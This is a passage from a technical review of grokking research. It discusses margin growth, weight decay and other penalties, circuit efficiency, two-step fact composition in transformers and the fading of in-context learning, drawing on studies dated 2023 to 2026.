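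The margin grows too slowly under plain gradient descent to explain how the network that Power's team trained generalized within a million steps. Adam may account for the difference. It divides by the size of recent gradients, so its updates do not shrink in proportion to the gradients, which has an effect similar to raising the learning rate. Slingshots may also have helped. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots move a network away from softmax collapse before the collapse stops all learning, but they do not establish the mechanism.

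Lyu's team also proved how weight decay speeds up the change in a homogeneous network that starts with large weights and an output of zero. At first the network is in the kernel regime, which Mohamadi and colleagues blame for the delay in modular addition. Weight decay shrinks the weights by a factor of e^(−λt), where λ is its strength. If the starting weights are A times a fixed reference size, they reach that size at

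t = (ln A) / λ

Around this time the network leaves the kernel regime, and its weights turn toward a point that satisfies the KKT conditions of the max-margin problem. Halving the weight decay doubles the time before this transition, but training still ends up solving the same problem, which is consistent with the efficiency explanation.

A larger margin does not always improve generalization. Lyu and colleagues constructed a linear classification task with 32 training points on which the early, kernel-like solution generalizes. Test accuracy first reached 100%, then fell to nearly 50% as the weights moved toward the larger margin. They call this misgrokking. The efficiency account would predict it when the solution that generalizes is the less efficient one. Explaining grokking on modular addition this way therefore requires showing that the rule has the larger margin.

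### From a larger margin to the trigonometric rule

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, proved this for a network with a single hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their input, where p is the modulus and the training set contains all p² sums. In every such network with the largest possible normalized margin, each neuron's weights follow cosines of a single frequency, and the phases for the two input numbers add up to the phase for the answer. The network as a whole uses every frequency.

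Other solutions fit the whole table without this structure, but their margin is smaller. A lookup table with all the answers is therefore less efficient than the trigonometric rule in such a network. This amounts to a proof of the efficiency account's second condition for the largest possible training set. The largest margin is

√(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1))

or about 0.00023 for p = 113. Since the scaling exponent of these networks is 3, the rule needs a norm of about 16 for a lead of 1, and this grows roughly in proportion to √p.

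Morwani and colleagues replace the ordinary parameter norm with one that cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector, adds the cubes and takes the cube root. Dividing a neuron's output among several copies leaves this norm unchanged but increases the ordinary norm when the exponent is 3, so the conclusion that all 56 frequencies appear may not hold for the ordinary norm. The preference for single frequencies seems more robust. When they trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 71 with the ordinary norm, a typical neuron had about 90% of its power in one frequency.

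A proof for the full table also leaves out grokking itself, because there are no unseen sums. It doesn't give the critical dataset size, the number of examples above which the rule is more efficient than memorizing. The theorem of Mohamadi and colleagues covers partial training sets, but it measures the margin relative to the largest single weight.

These results suggest why a network might learn the rule without weight decay, but they are not a proof. Lyu and Li's theorem describes the path of gradient descent, but it allows the path to end at a poor solution. Morwani's theorem identifies the best solution for the full table without showing that gradient descent reaches it. The three theorems also use different measures of the weights or different types of network.

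### What remains unproved for transformers trained with Adam

The networks in most grokking experiments fit the assumptions of these theorems less well. A transformer with softmax attention is not homogeneous, because doubling the weights that determine where it attends makes the attention more concentrated rather than just multiplying the output by a constant. Prieto and colleagues treat transformers without added constants as approximately homogeneous, and found that the gradients in their transformers also came to point partly along the weights. But nobody has proved that the normalized margin of such a transformer keeps rising, and without a single scaling exponent it is not clear how to define that margin.

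A second gap concerns Adam, which experiments on grokking normally use with momentum, meaning that each update also includes a running average of earlier gradients. Thilak and colleagues cite a proof that homogeneous networks approach a maximum-margin direction, but it covers only Adam without momentum and RMSProp, a relative of Adam. The proof does not predict slingshots either. All these theorems also assume exact arithmetic, whereas in an actual run softmax collapse can stop the margin from growing.

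Training may favor some solutions for reasons other than efficiency. Lyu and colleagues describe a simple linear model in which random noise in the labels leads to delayed generalization without weight decay. The noise slowly moves the model toward solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

Varma and colleagues propose that weight decay and one or more other effects add up to determine how fast a network moves from memorizing to the rule. If so, the delay should measurably level off as weight decay approaches zero, rather than growing without limit as it would if weight decay were the only cause. For example, suppose the other effects alone would take a million steps, and weight decay alone would take 10,000 steps at a strength of 1 and proportionally longer at lower strengths. If the speeds add, grokking would take about 9,900 steps at a strength of 1, 500,000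 at 0.01 and a million at zero.

Such an experiment would have to prevent softmax collapse, because otherwise the networks with the weakest decay could stop learning before they grok. It should record the leads as well as the norm. One could then take the network before and after it generalizes, scale the output layer of each version until both have the same smallest lead, and compare their norms. If the version that generalizes has the larger norm, parameter efficiency cannot be the reason for the switch.

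## Replacing the ordinary parameter norm with another penalty

The account measures a circuit's efficiency by the parameter norm it needs, because weight decay penalizes the square of that norm. But training can use other penalties, such as the sum of the weights' absolute values, and a solution with a low penalty of one kind may have a high penalty of another. The account also assumes that weight decay moves a network toward the smallest norm with which it can fit its data. For squared-error loss, mathematicians have proved that the network moves in that direction, but not that it reaches the minimum.

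### Fitting first, shrinking later

In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trains a model with only two weights on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model outputs w₁ times the first number plus w₂ times the second. The weights start at (−1, 1) and quickly reach about (0, 2). These weights fit the example, but the model is then just doubling the second number, so 3 + 5 gives 10. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights to about (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly.

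The loss on this example depends only on w₁ + w₂, so it changes both weights equally, and only weight decay changes the difference between them. If the penalty is (λ/2) × norm², the difference after time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) is 2e^(−λt). It falls to a tenth of its initial value after 230 units of time when λ is 0.01, and after 2,300 when λ is 0.001.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that the same two stages occur much more generally. They study gradient flow on a loss F with weight decay λ:

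dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

They assume that F is smooth, that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay, and that the solutions training can reach form a smooth surface of minima. As λ approaches zero, training first follows the path it would take without weight decay, until it reaches this surface. After a time of order 1/λ, it drifts along the surface. With time measured as s = λt, the drift is

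dw/ds = −P(w) w

where P(w) keeps only the part of a movement that runs along the surface. Weight decay by itself would shrink all the weights in proportion, which is the −w in the formula. But on this slow time scale the loss gradient is multiplied by 1/λ, so it corrects any step off the surface almost immediately. What remains is the direction along the surface in which the norm falls fastest.

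With squared error, all perfect fits give the same logits on the training examples, so a falling norm among them means rising efficiency. The theorem therefore supports the central idea of the efficiency account in this setting. But like Lyu and Li's theorem, it allows training to end at a solution that is not the most efficient, because the drift can stop wherever no small movement along the surface reduces the norm.

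The theorem also implies nothing about test error. If the rule behind Musat's example had been "double the second number", the model would have learned it in the first stage and weight decay would then have removed it.

Cross-entropy, the loss in most grokking experiments, violates the second assumption, because without weight decay the weights keep growing after the network gets every training example right. Lyu and colleagues' theorem for homogeneous networks covers that case and also gives a delay inversely proportional to λ. According to *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026), most of the delay that a large norm causes under cross-entropy comes from the larger logits it produces.

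Measurements by Truong and colleagues fit the idea that training follows a fixed path at different speeds. With weight decay at 3, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the time to grokking sevenfold, but the norm at which the network grokked stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

### Modular addition with a perfect fit from the first step

Musat proves that near the set of perfect fits, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to that set, so the loss hardly moves the network along it. He also tested the drift on addition modulo 11. He trained five small two-layer networks with squared error and compared each update with the direction along the set of perfect fits that reduces the norm fastest. The updates matched that direction most closely while the networks were grokking. The test set had only seven sums, but the comparison of directions does not depend on the test set.

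In a second experiment, he removed the fitting stage altogether. He assumed that the second layer always has the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly, given what the first layer currently passes on. The cost of a first layer W₁ is then

cost(W₁) = λ‖W₁‖² + λ Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)

where H holds the outputs of the hidden units on the training examples and Y the right answers. The second term is the squared norm of the second layer, times λ. It is large when examples with different answers produce nearly the same hidden outputs, since only large weights can then tell them apart. Lowering the total means finding small first-layer weights from which small second-layer weights can read off the answers.

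Musat simulated this for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden units and 70% of the 703 unordered pairs as training data. The training loss was zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000. By then, the first layer had arranged the numbers on circles, as the trigonometric rule requires.

This is strong evidence that reducing the norm can build the rule by itself once no training errors remain to learn from. But the result comes from a simulation in which the second layer adapts instantly, and the 70% training set is large. The efficiency account predicts that the same procedure will fail to find the rule when examples are scarce enough, a case Musat did not try.

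### When a smaller norm leads to the wrong solution

In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replace the squared norm with a general penalty h, so that training minimizes the loss plus λh. They prove that, under certain conditions at the starting weights, a small λ again produces two stages. Training first fits the data, and the penalty then approaches its lowest value among the perfect fits over on the order of 1/(ηλ) more steps, where η is the learning rate. The model then generalizes if the perfect fit with the lowest penalty is also the one that generalizes.

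Different penalties can rank the same solutions differently, even in a model with two weights. Suppose the model should learn the rule "give the second number", and its only training example is the pair (1, 2) with the answer 2.

| Weights | Answer to (1, 2) | Answer to (3, 1) | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

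Both solutions fit the example. The first is the rule and has the lowest possible sum of absolute values, while the second has the lowest possible sum of squares but gets the new pair wrong. Small weights add very little to the penalty when squared, so ordinary weight decay favors many small weights, while the absolute-value penalty favors a few larger ones. Favoring small weights helps in Musat's example. There, (0, 2) and (1, 1) have the same sum of absolute values, so only the squared penalty leads to (1, 1), which is addition.

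Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues studied the same conflict at a larger scale. Their model had to find 100 coefficients, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a small absolute-value penalty, the model fitted the measurements first and found the right coefficients much later. It could not find them with ordinary weight decay, no matter how long it trained, because the fit with the smallest norm leaves out every part of the true solution that the 30 measurements do not detect.

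Yet the curves can look like grokking. When the team started from large weights and used slight weight decay, the test error stayed high for a long time and then dropped abruptly along with the norm. Weight decay was removing leftovers of the starting weights that the measurements could not detect. The error levelled off well above zero, and the coefficients were still wrong. The team calls this "grokking without understanding", a term from earlier work on linear classifiers.

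On modular addition, the penalties gave much more similar results. The team trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the sums modulo 97, penalizing the squared norm, the sum of absolute values or the nuclear norm, which favors low-rank matrices. The network grokked with all three penalties, and took longer when ηλ was smaller. With the absolute-value penalty, it generalized even though the ordinary norm rose, so a falling ordinary norm is not a dependable sign of generalization when training penalizes something else. The rise in norm does not show that the rule the network learned was inefficient in the ordinary sense, because the team did not compare norms at equal logits.

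### The same weight decay in a different architecture

Ordinary weight decay can act as a different penalty if the network represents the same function in another way. Suppose a model replaces a coefficient a with the product of two weights, u and v. The penalty is then ½(u² + v²). For a given a, its minimum is |a|, reached when u and v have the same size. If a = 4, weights of 2 and 2 give a penalty of 4, while weights of 4 and 1 give 8.5. Weight decay on u and v therefore acts as a penalty on the absolute value of a, which favors sparse solutions.

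This affects whether a model groks. When Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues wrote each coefficient as a product of more than two weights, and used large starting weights and slight ordinary weight decay, the model actually recovered the sparse solution. The model with one weight per coefficient could compute the same functions, but it showed only the misleading drop in test error.

Matrices behave similarly. The singular values of a matrix measure the strength of the independent patterns it combines. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and its nuclear norm is their sum. If a network represents a matrix as a product of two others, weight decay on the factors amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on the product. Boursier and colleagues used this set-up to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries. The model fitted those entries quickly but got the rest wrong. Later, all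 but three of the learned matrix's singular values shrank toward zero, and the remaining three approached the true ones. When Tikeng Notsawo's team trained a matrix directly rather than as a product, they had to add the nuclear norm to the loss to get this result.

In some architectures, ordinary weight decay has hardly any direct effect on what a layer computes. Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, examines transformers that rescale their queries and keys, which determine the attention pattern, to a fixed length. Doubling the weights that produce the queries and keys therefore doesn't change the layer's output. The scaling exponent of these weights is zero, so a given logit doesn't require them to have any particular norm. Weight decay shrinks them without making the function simpler.

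Li compared ordinary decay with a penalty close to the nuclear norm, which reduces a matrix's smaller singular values to zero first and so changes their relative sizes as well as the matrix's overall size. When a two-layer transformer was trained on 40% of the sums modulo 97, this low-rank penalty brought it above 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while ordinary decay left it below 50%. Ordinary decay worked with more data and a higher strength, presumably because it still acts on the other parts of the network. The comparison is preliminary because Li does not report repeated seeds and applied the low-rank penalty only to matrices inside the transformer blocks, whereas ordinary decay also applied to matrices outside them.

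The effect of weight decay also depends on the optimizer. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, the best weight decay for a transformer trained with AdamW was 5,000 times as strong as the best for a simpler network trained with ordinary gradient descent. Two experiments with the same nominal weight decay may therefore differ greatly in how strongly they shrink the weights.

### Two exact fits, one of them useless

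A slight change of penalty can decide everything. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, prove this for a linear model that must find p coefficients from n measurements without noise, where p is far larger than n. About n/L of the coefficients are 1 or −1, with L = 2 ln(p/n), and the rest are zero. The penalty is the sum of absolute values with a discount for coefficients that are all about the same size:

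penalty of b = minimum over b = u + v of [ Σ|uⱼ| + (p/c) × √(2/(πL)) × max|vⱼ| ]

The constant c sets the discount. Training error goes to zero as n and p grow, whether c is below or above 1. But the model recovers the true coefficients when c is below 1, while its test error when c is above 1 is the same as if it always predicted zero.

A rough calculation shows where the jump comes from. With a thousand measurements and a million coefficients, L is 13.8 and the true solution has about 72 nonzero coefficients, so its penalty is about 72. A dense solution can also match the measurements if every coefficient has a size of about 0.00034 and the right sign. The absolute values of its coefficients sum to 336, but the discount reduces its penalty to about 72/c.

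| c | Penalty of the sparse solution | Penalty of the dense solution | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72 | 80 | The true coefficients |
| 1.1 | 72 | 66 | An exact fit that fails on new data |

The squares of the dense solution's coefficients sum to only 0.11, compared with 72 for the true coefficients. On a new measurement the signs no longer line up, so the tiny contributions mostly cancel and the prediction is close to zero. The dense solution corresponds to memorization here, and the training error does not show which solution the model has found.

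The theorem compares finished solutions and doesn't cover how long training takes to reach them. It also assumes that the true solution is sparse. For the more familiar penalties Σ|bⱼ|^r with 1 ≤ r < 2, Kur and colleagues show that an exact fit predicts worse than a nearly exact one if the true coefficients follow a bell curve. With noisy data, the same is true of the absolute-value penalty (r = 1) even when the true solution is sparse.

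They looked for a similar pattern in a one-block transformer trained on half of a multiplication table modulo 97, with AdamW and cross-entropy. They left the penalty unchanged and instead multiplied the logits by a constant before computing the loss, because earlier work links a small output scale to learning that favors sparse solutions. As they expected, the validation loss fell more late in training, when the training loss was already low, at smaller output scales.

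The experiment only weakly supports the theorem. For scales above 1, the team divided the learning rate by the square of the scale but did not change the weight decay setting, so at a scale of 10 each step shrank the weights by only a hundredth as much. This weaker decay could explain part of the difference at those scales. At scales of 1 and below, the team adjusted the setting to keep the decay per step constant, so that half of the comparison is more informative. Nobody has yet worked out in what sense the multiplication rule is sparse inside a transformer, or measured whether these networks learned sparser solutions.

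### Delayed generalization without a network

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in models that have no circuits. One is a linear classifier that takes a number x and three distracting features, x², x³ and sin(100x), and trains on two examples. It started with a weight of 0.9 on each distracting feature and almost zero on x. Training accuracy was high by about epoch 20, but validation accuracy caught up only around epoch 2,000 and did not always reach 100%. The classifier did not grok without weight decay.

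Miller and colleagues also used Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between a new input and known examples. Training adjusts a few settings, such as how quickly similarity fades with distance, by balancing fit against a complexity term. On a sine wave, they tried three starting points, and generalization came late only when the model started out fitting the data but was too complex. In two classification tasks, grokking disappeared when they dropped the complexity term. They note that training on these two tasks also shifts the baseline against which the term measures complexity, so its values early and late in a run are not strictly comparable.

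They propose that grokking occurs when complex solutions with low error are easier to reach than simple ones, and a penalty slowly moves the model from a complex solution to a simple one. This is the efficiency account with "complexity" in place of parameter norm and no competing mechanisms. A delayed rise in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence for two circuits, even if it disappears when the penalty is removed. The evidence specific to Varma's account comes from the critical dataset size and ungrokking.

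### Efficient under which penalty?

One theoretical result suggests why the ordinary norm works as often as it does. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights are multiples of a fixed step. If the shortest program for a function has length K, the smallest norm with which such a network can compute the function, in units of the step, approaches K/log₂K as K grows. A program that lists stored answers gets longer with every answer, so with enough answers it is longer than a program for addition, whose length stays fixed.

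The result is the same for absolute values, squares or any other power. Every nonzero weight has a magnitude of at least one step, so the network with the smallest norm has few nonzero weights, and spreading a computation over many tiny weights no longer lowers the norm. The dense solution in the example above, with a million weights of 0.00034, could not exist if the step were 0.01, but the step in an ordinary training run is far smaller. The result also applies only to the network with the smallest norm, which training may never find, and only to functions whose shortest programs are very long, which excludes modular addition.

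So the efficiency account needs a more careful definition. One circuit is more efficient than another if, in a given architecture, it can produce logits of the same size with a lower minimum value of the penalty used in training. Varma and colleagues' theorem about how weight is divided among circuits already allows for other powers of the norm, but they measured efficiency only with the ordinary norm, in one kind of transformer. Their finding that the rule is more efficient than memorizing above roughly 500 to 1,000 examples was established only for that combination of task, network and penalty.

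Under this definition, switching to a different penalty could change the critical dataset size, but changing only the penalty's strength should not. We can't tell from Li's runs whether switching penalties has this effect, because they all had a fixed number of steps. Ungrokking would be a better test. If the absolute-value penalty penalizes memorization more heavily relative to the general rule than the squared norm does, a network that already generalizes should keep the rule on smaller datasets than it would under the squared norm.

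The definition is useful only if researchers identify the penalty before they see the result, because for almost any network that generalizes, someone could find a measure by which its solution has a low penalty. When a network groks with no explicit penalty, researchers first have to establish what its training favors.

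## Two-step fact questions and in-context learning

A network that has learned the rule for modular addition doesn't need to store individual answers, because the rule gives all of them. But a language model has to store most facts about the world whatever rules it learns, because they are arbitrary. Researchers have applied the efficiency account to two cases closer to language modeling. In one, a transformer learns single facts and has to combine two of them. In the other, a transformer can answer either from examples in its prompt or from answers stored in its weights.

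### Combining two stored facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. In their illustration, which uses real facts, the network is given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964" and must complete "Barack's wife is born in" with 1964, without writing down any intermediate step. Michelle, who links the two facts, is called the bridge.

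The main experiments used 2,000 entities, each with 20 randomly chosen relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 single facts. The training set contained all of these and a random selection of two-step facts. Wang's team kept 5% of the single facts out of the two-step examples, so these appeared in training only on their own. The team could then test the network on new combinations of the other 95% and on combinations of the held-back facts.

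With 7.2 two-step facts for every ordinary single fact, the network got over 99% of the training examples right after about 14,000 training steps. Its accuracy on new combinations of ordinary facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then, but came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Its accuracy on combinations of held-back facts did not improve even after 2 million steps.

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out what had changed inside the network. They converted its intermediate signals into scores for possible answers, which showed what the network had computed by each layer. They also replaced one signal at a time with the corresponding signal from a slightly different question and checked whether the final answer changed.

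After grokking, the network's lower layers look up the first fact to produce the bridge, and its upper layers use the bridge to look up the second fact. Before grokking, replacing the signal that carries the bridge had little effect on the answer, so Wang's team concludes that the network was mostly recalling memorized answers directly from the question. The effect of replacing this signal grew smoothly during grokking, although training accuracy was already nearly perfect.

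### A critical ratio instead of a critical size

Wang and colleagues explain the switch by circuit efficiency, but they count stored facts instead of measuring parameter norms. The memorizing circuit has to store all the single facts and all the two-step facts in the training set. The generalizing circuit stores the single facts in the lower layers and stores those that serve as a second step again in the upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of any fact.

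The table gives these counts for the ordinary facts. The last two columns show the number of stored facts as a multiple of the number of single facts.

| Two-step facts per single fact | Share of all possible two-step facts | Stored by the memorizing circuit | Stored by the generalizing circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3.6 | 19% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 7.2 | 38% | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 95% | 19 | 2.0 |

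Weight decay should favor the generalizing circuit more strongly as the ratio rises, and the network did generalize faster at higher ratios. At a ratio of 18, it answered 96.7% of the new combinations correctly before it had finished fitting the training set. Stronger weight decay also made it grok sooner.

Wang's team then kept the ratio at 9 and varied the number of entities, which changes the numbers of single and two-step facts in proportion. The delay between fitting the training set and generalizing, measured in epochs, stayed about the same. The team concludes that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, and presents this as a correction to explanations based on a critical dataset size.

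The result fits the reasoning behind the term "critical dataset size" better than it fits the term itself. In modular addition, the generalizing circuit can handle every new sum without storing more. Here, single facts are arbitrary, so both circuits have to store each new one, and new two-step facts are the only ones the generalizing circuit can handle without storing more. The threshold should therefore be a ratio of two-step to single facts or, for a fixed set of single facts, a number of two-step facts.

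The critical ratio can't be found by counting facts. The generalizing circuit stores fewer facts at every ratio above zero, because one extra copy of a fact serves every two-step fact that ends with it. Memorizing can be more efficient only because of factors the count leaves out, such as the weights that connect the two steps, which Wang's team assumes are negligible. The experiments also measure how quickly networks generalize, not which circuit they would end up with at a very low ratio. One could look for the critical ratio with an ungrokking experiment that removes two-step facts from the training data but keeps all the single facts.

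The ratio is also hard to separate from the share of possible two-step facts that the network has seen. With 20 relations per entity, a ratio of 9 always amounts to about 47% of them, however many entities there are. The constant delay could therefore also mean that the network needs to see a certain share of the possible facts. Changing the number of relations per entity would distinguish the two explanations.

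*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the ratio to real-world facts. It proposes a minimum ratio that each relation must reach before a network can use that relation in multi-step questions, but describes its thresholds as approximate and dependent on the architecture.

Results on longer chains of facts suggest that efficiency is only part of the reason networks need so many examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on chains of two, three and four facts. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain. But by Wang's count, the generalizing circuit needs at most one more copy of the facts for each additional step, so the number of examples at which it becomes more efficient should grow no faster than the number of steps. The remaining examples are probably needed because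 the circuit is hard to find. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues reduced the amount of data needed by teaching the task in stages, but it still grew exponentially.

### An efficient solution that is not fully general

Efficiency also explains why the network fails on held-back facts. No training example uses these facts as a second step, so copying them into the upper layers would increase the norm without lowering the loss. The more efficient solution therefore works only for facts that the network has already had to combine, whereas in modular addition, the more efficient solution above the critical dataset size works on every input.

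Wang and colleagues also tried a comparison task. The network learned attributes of 1,000 entities, such as their ages, and had to compare two entities. One copy of each fact is enough for this task, because the network could look up both values at the same time in the same layers. Again it generalized only long after it had fitted the training data, but this time it also succeeded on the held-back facts.

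In another test, the team made the upper four layers of the two-step network share weights with the lower four, so that both steps could use the same stored facts. This network did learn to combine held-back facts, though much more slowly than it learned to combine ordinary facts.

### Facts that join an existing route

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied transformers with shared weights in more detail. They used the same kind of data, with 18 two-step facts per single fact, and tested the networks on combinations of held-back facts. Their main network fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge began to appear consistently in its middle layers for the test questions. The network still had to learn to use it, and its answers settled only after a million steps.

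A second network received extra training questions that combined each held-back fact with an ordinary one, with the held-back fact first in some questions and second in others. It never saw the test questions, in which both facts were held back. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer it gave to a test question went through the bridge, just as in the network that had grokked. The two networks also did equally well when the researchers later taught them new facts. Kaiyu He's team concludes that the network builds the two-step route early, for the ordinary facts, and that grokking gradually brings the other facts into it rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

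Wang's team used efficiency to explain a different delay. At a ratio of 18, Wang's network generalized to ordinary facts almost without delay, so Kaiyu He's networks probably had little memorization of those facts to replace. They also had no memorized answers to the test questions to replace, because those questions were not in the training set. Kaiyu He's team also did not measure norms. The results therefore do not refute the claim that weight decay moves a network from memorized answers to the two-step route.

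Wang's measurements also make it less plausible that a complete new circuit takes over the whole task at once. The bridge was already present in the middle layers when grokking began, presumably because the network needs the same lookup for single facts, and mainly the second step formed during grokking. The memorizing and generalizing circuits therefore seem to coexist with components used for both single facts and combinations, and the replacement may happen one step or one group of facts at a time.

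In another run, the extra questions used the held-back facts only as second steps. Test accuracy again rose long after training accuracy, but the correct bridge did not appear in the middle layers. Kaiyu He's team calls this "fake grokking". A network can evidently produce grokking's typical accuracy curves without forming the circuit researchers expect.

The team then continued training the networks on 2,000 new single facts and 8,000 old ones, with two-step questions that used only the old facts. When a test question used a new fact as its first step, networks with the two-step route could often find the bridge and complete the answer immediately. When the new fact was the second step, they found the bridge but could not finish without another long period of training or many more examples that combined the new facts. The network with fake grokking memorized the new facts but did not learn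 to combine them with old ones.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) also reports that networks need training questions that match the test questions in a specific way, and suggests that this is why knowledge from single facts transfers poorly to multi-step questions. The efficiency account assumes that a generalizing circuit can handle new examples without needing larger weights. In these networks, that holds for new combinations of familiar facts but not for new facts.

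### Answers from the prompt or from memory

Large language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on a task that can be solved either by in-context learning or by memorization. Each input has eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the network can copy the label from one of them. Each of the 1,600 characters also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can instead memorize the labels.

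To test for in-context learning, the researchers replaced the familiar labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random for each input so that memorized labels were useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then slowly declined over tens of millions of steps, while the training loss kept falling and the network got slightly better at answering from memory. An earlier study used the same settings but stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability reached its peak.

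As in ungrokking, the network loses the more general strategy, but here the training data stay the same. Aaditya Singh's team describes the change as the opposite of grokking, so they tried penalizing the squared weights. With a moderate penalty, in-context learning no longer faded during the training period, and memorization faded instead. They infer that in-context learning has a lower weight norm than memorization. With a stronger penalty, in-context learning faded again but memorization did not replace it, probably because the network was too constrained to do either well.

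Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains this too. Copying a label from the prompt works for any character, while memorizing takes more norm for every character the network stores. Given enough characters, weight decay should favor copying. The more efficient circuit forms first here, unlike in grokking, so weight decay prevents a switch between circuits instead of causing one.

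Some of the other experiments by Aaditya Singh's team fit this reading. In-context learning became stronger and faded more slowly when there were more characters. Weight decay on the attention layers alone did not stop the fading, but weight decay on either the image encoder or the feed-forward layers reduced it. Earlier work had found that transformers store facts mainly in their feed-forward layers, so weight decay helped where it discouraged memorizing. However, the team did not compare the norms of the two strategies at equal logits. They inferred which strategy has the lower norm from the effect of weight decay, so that effect is not independent evidence that a lower norm is the cause.

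The runs without a penalty are harder to explain. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent by itself favors efficient circuits. If so, and if copying from the prompt is more efficient, in-context learning should survive without a penalty.

Aaditya Singh's team offers a possible reason why it did not. Attention never concentrates completely on one item, so the network always copies a mixture of the right label and others. Memorizing labels might therefore allow a slightly lower loss, even when both strategies always give the right answer. With a weight penalty, the smaller norm needed for copying could outweigh this difference. Without one, even a small advantage in loss could eventually lead the network to rely on memorization. The efficiency account compares circuits that can reach the same logits, and it explains less when one of them needs very large weights to do so.

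### Two strategies that share a layer

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* examines the same fading in a smaller transformer, with two attention layers and only two labeled images before the one to classify. It finds that the late strategy is only partly memorization. The network had learned which label goes with which character, but it used this knowledge to choose among the labels in the prompt. It was right only 0.08% of the time when the correct label was missing from the prompt. When the label was there but next to the wrong image, the network nearly always picked it.

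The early and late strategies also share most of their second layer, which finds a label and copies it. They differ in the first layer. At first, some of its attention heads pass information about each image to the label that follows it, so the second layer can look for a matching image. Later, the heads attend to the label itself, and the second layer looks for the label that belongs to the character. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network from after the initial plateau, the network's behavior hardly changed.

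As in the efficiency account, training favors the slower strategy in the long run. But the two strategies share a layer, which is a reason not to treat them as separate circuits, each with its own norm. Also, in the paper's mathematical model, the preference for the slower strategy comes from the loss, not from a penalty on the weights.

That model suggested a way to stop the fading without weight decay. In the original task, the matching image in the prompt is usually a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers used the same drawing instead, in-context learning persisted in both the small transformer and a 12-layer one. This supports the idea that imperfect matching puts in-context learning at a disadvantage.

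An explanation based on efficiency is still possible. Identical images are easier to match, so the network may need smaller weights to give the copied label the same lead over other labels. Nobody measured this, and the paper reports no runs with weight decay that would show how the two influences combine. The fading itself seems robust, since *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) also reports it in transformers that classify random points instead of images.

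### Many circuits and no perfect score

These experiments all use artificial tasks, and Varma and colleagues expect their account to be less precise in more realistic ones. A language model's predictions depend on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the corresponding circuits to differ widely in efficiency and learning speed. Modular addition is unusual because its circuits fall into two groups with nothing in between. With many intermediate circuits, a network could move gradually from one to the next, and its test performance would improve without a sudden jump.

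Efficiency is also harder to define when no circuit gets every training example right. Suppose a circuit chooses between two answers, is correct 80% of the time, and always favors its choice by the same logit margin. Cross-entropy is lowest when that margin is ln 4, or about 1.4. Increasing it further raises the total loss on wrong answers by more than it lowers the total loss on right ones. Producing large logits from small weights is therefore no longer an advantage in itself, and two circuits that are right on different examples cannot be ranked by norm alone.

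Parameter norm may also not be the main constraint. Varma and colleagues mention two others, the limited room for signals inside a network and interference between circuits. In Aaditya Singh's experiments, in-context learning faded more slowly in wider networks, which suggests that such limits matter. Widening the network consistently improved memorization when that was the only useful strategy, but not in-context learning, so the slower fading probably came from less competition between memorization and in-context learning.

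*Understanding Knowledge Acquisition and Release in Language Models via Circuits* examines Llama-3.2-1B on tasks such as recalling facts and commonsense reasoning. It finds evidence that grokking and forgetting are associated with changes in how stable the model's circuits are across related tasks. This stability can be measured on many tasks, but the study does not measure parameter norm, so it does not test whether training favors efficient circuits.

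### Is a theory of grokking worth having?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) doubt that explaining grokking is useful for its own sake. They point out that it occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets, that it becomes less extreme with more data, and that researchers usually have to inflate the initial weights to produce it elsewhere. They argue that because grokking causes no practical problem, an explanation that applies only to it is worth little more than the solution to a puzzle.

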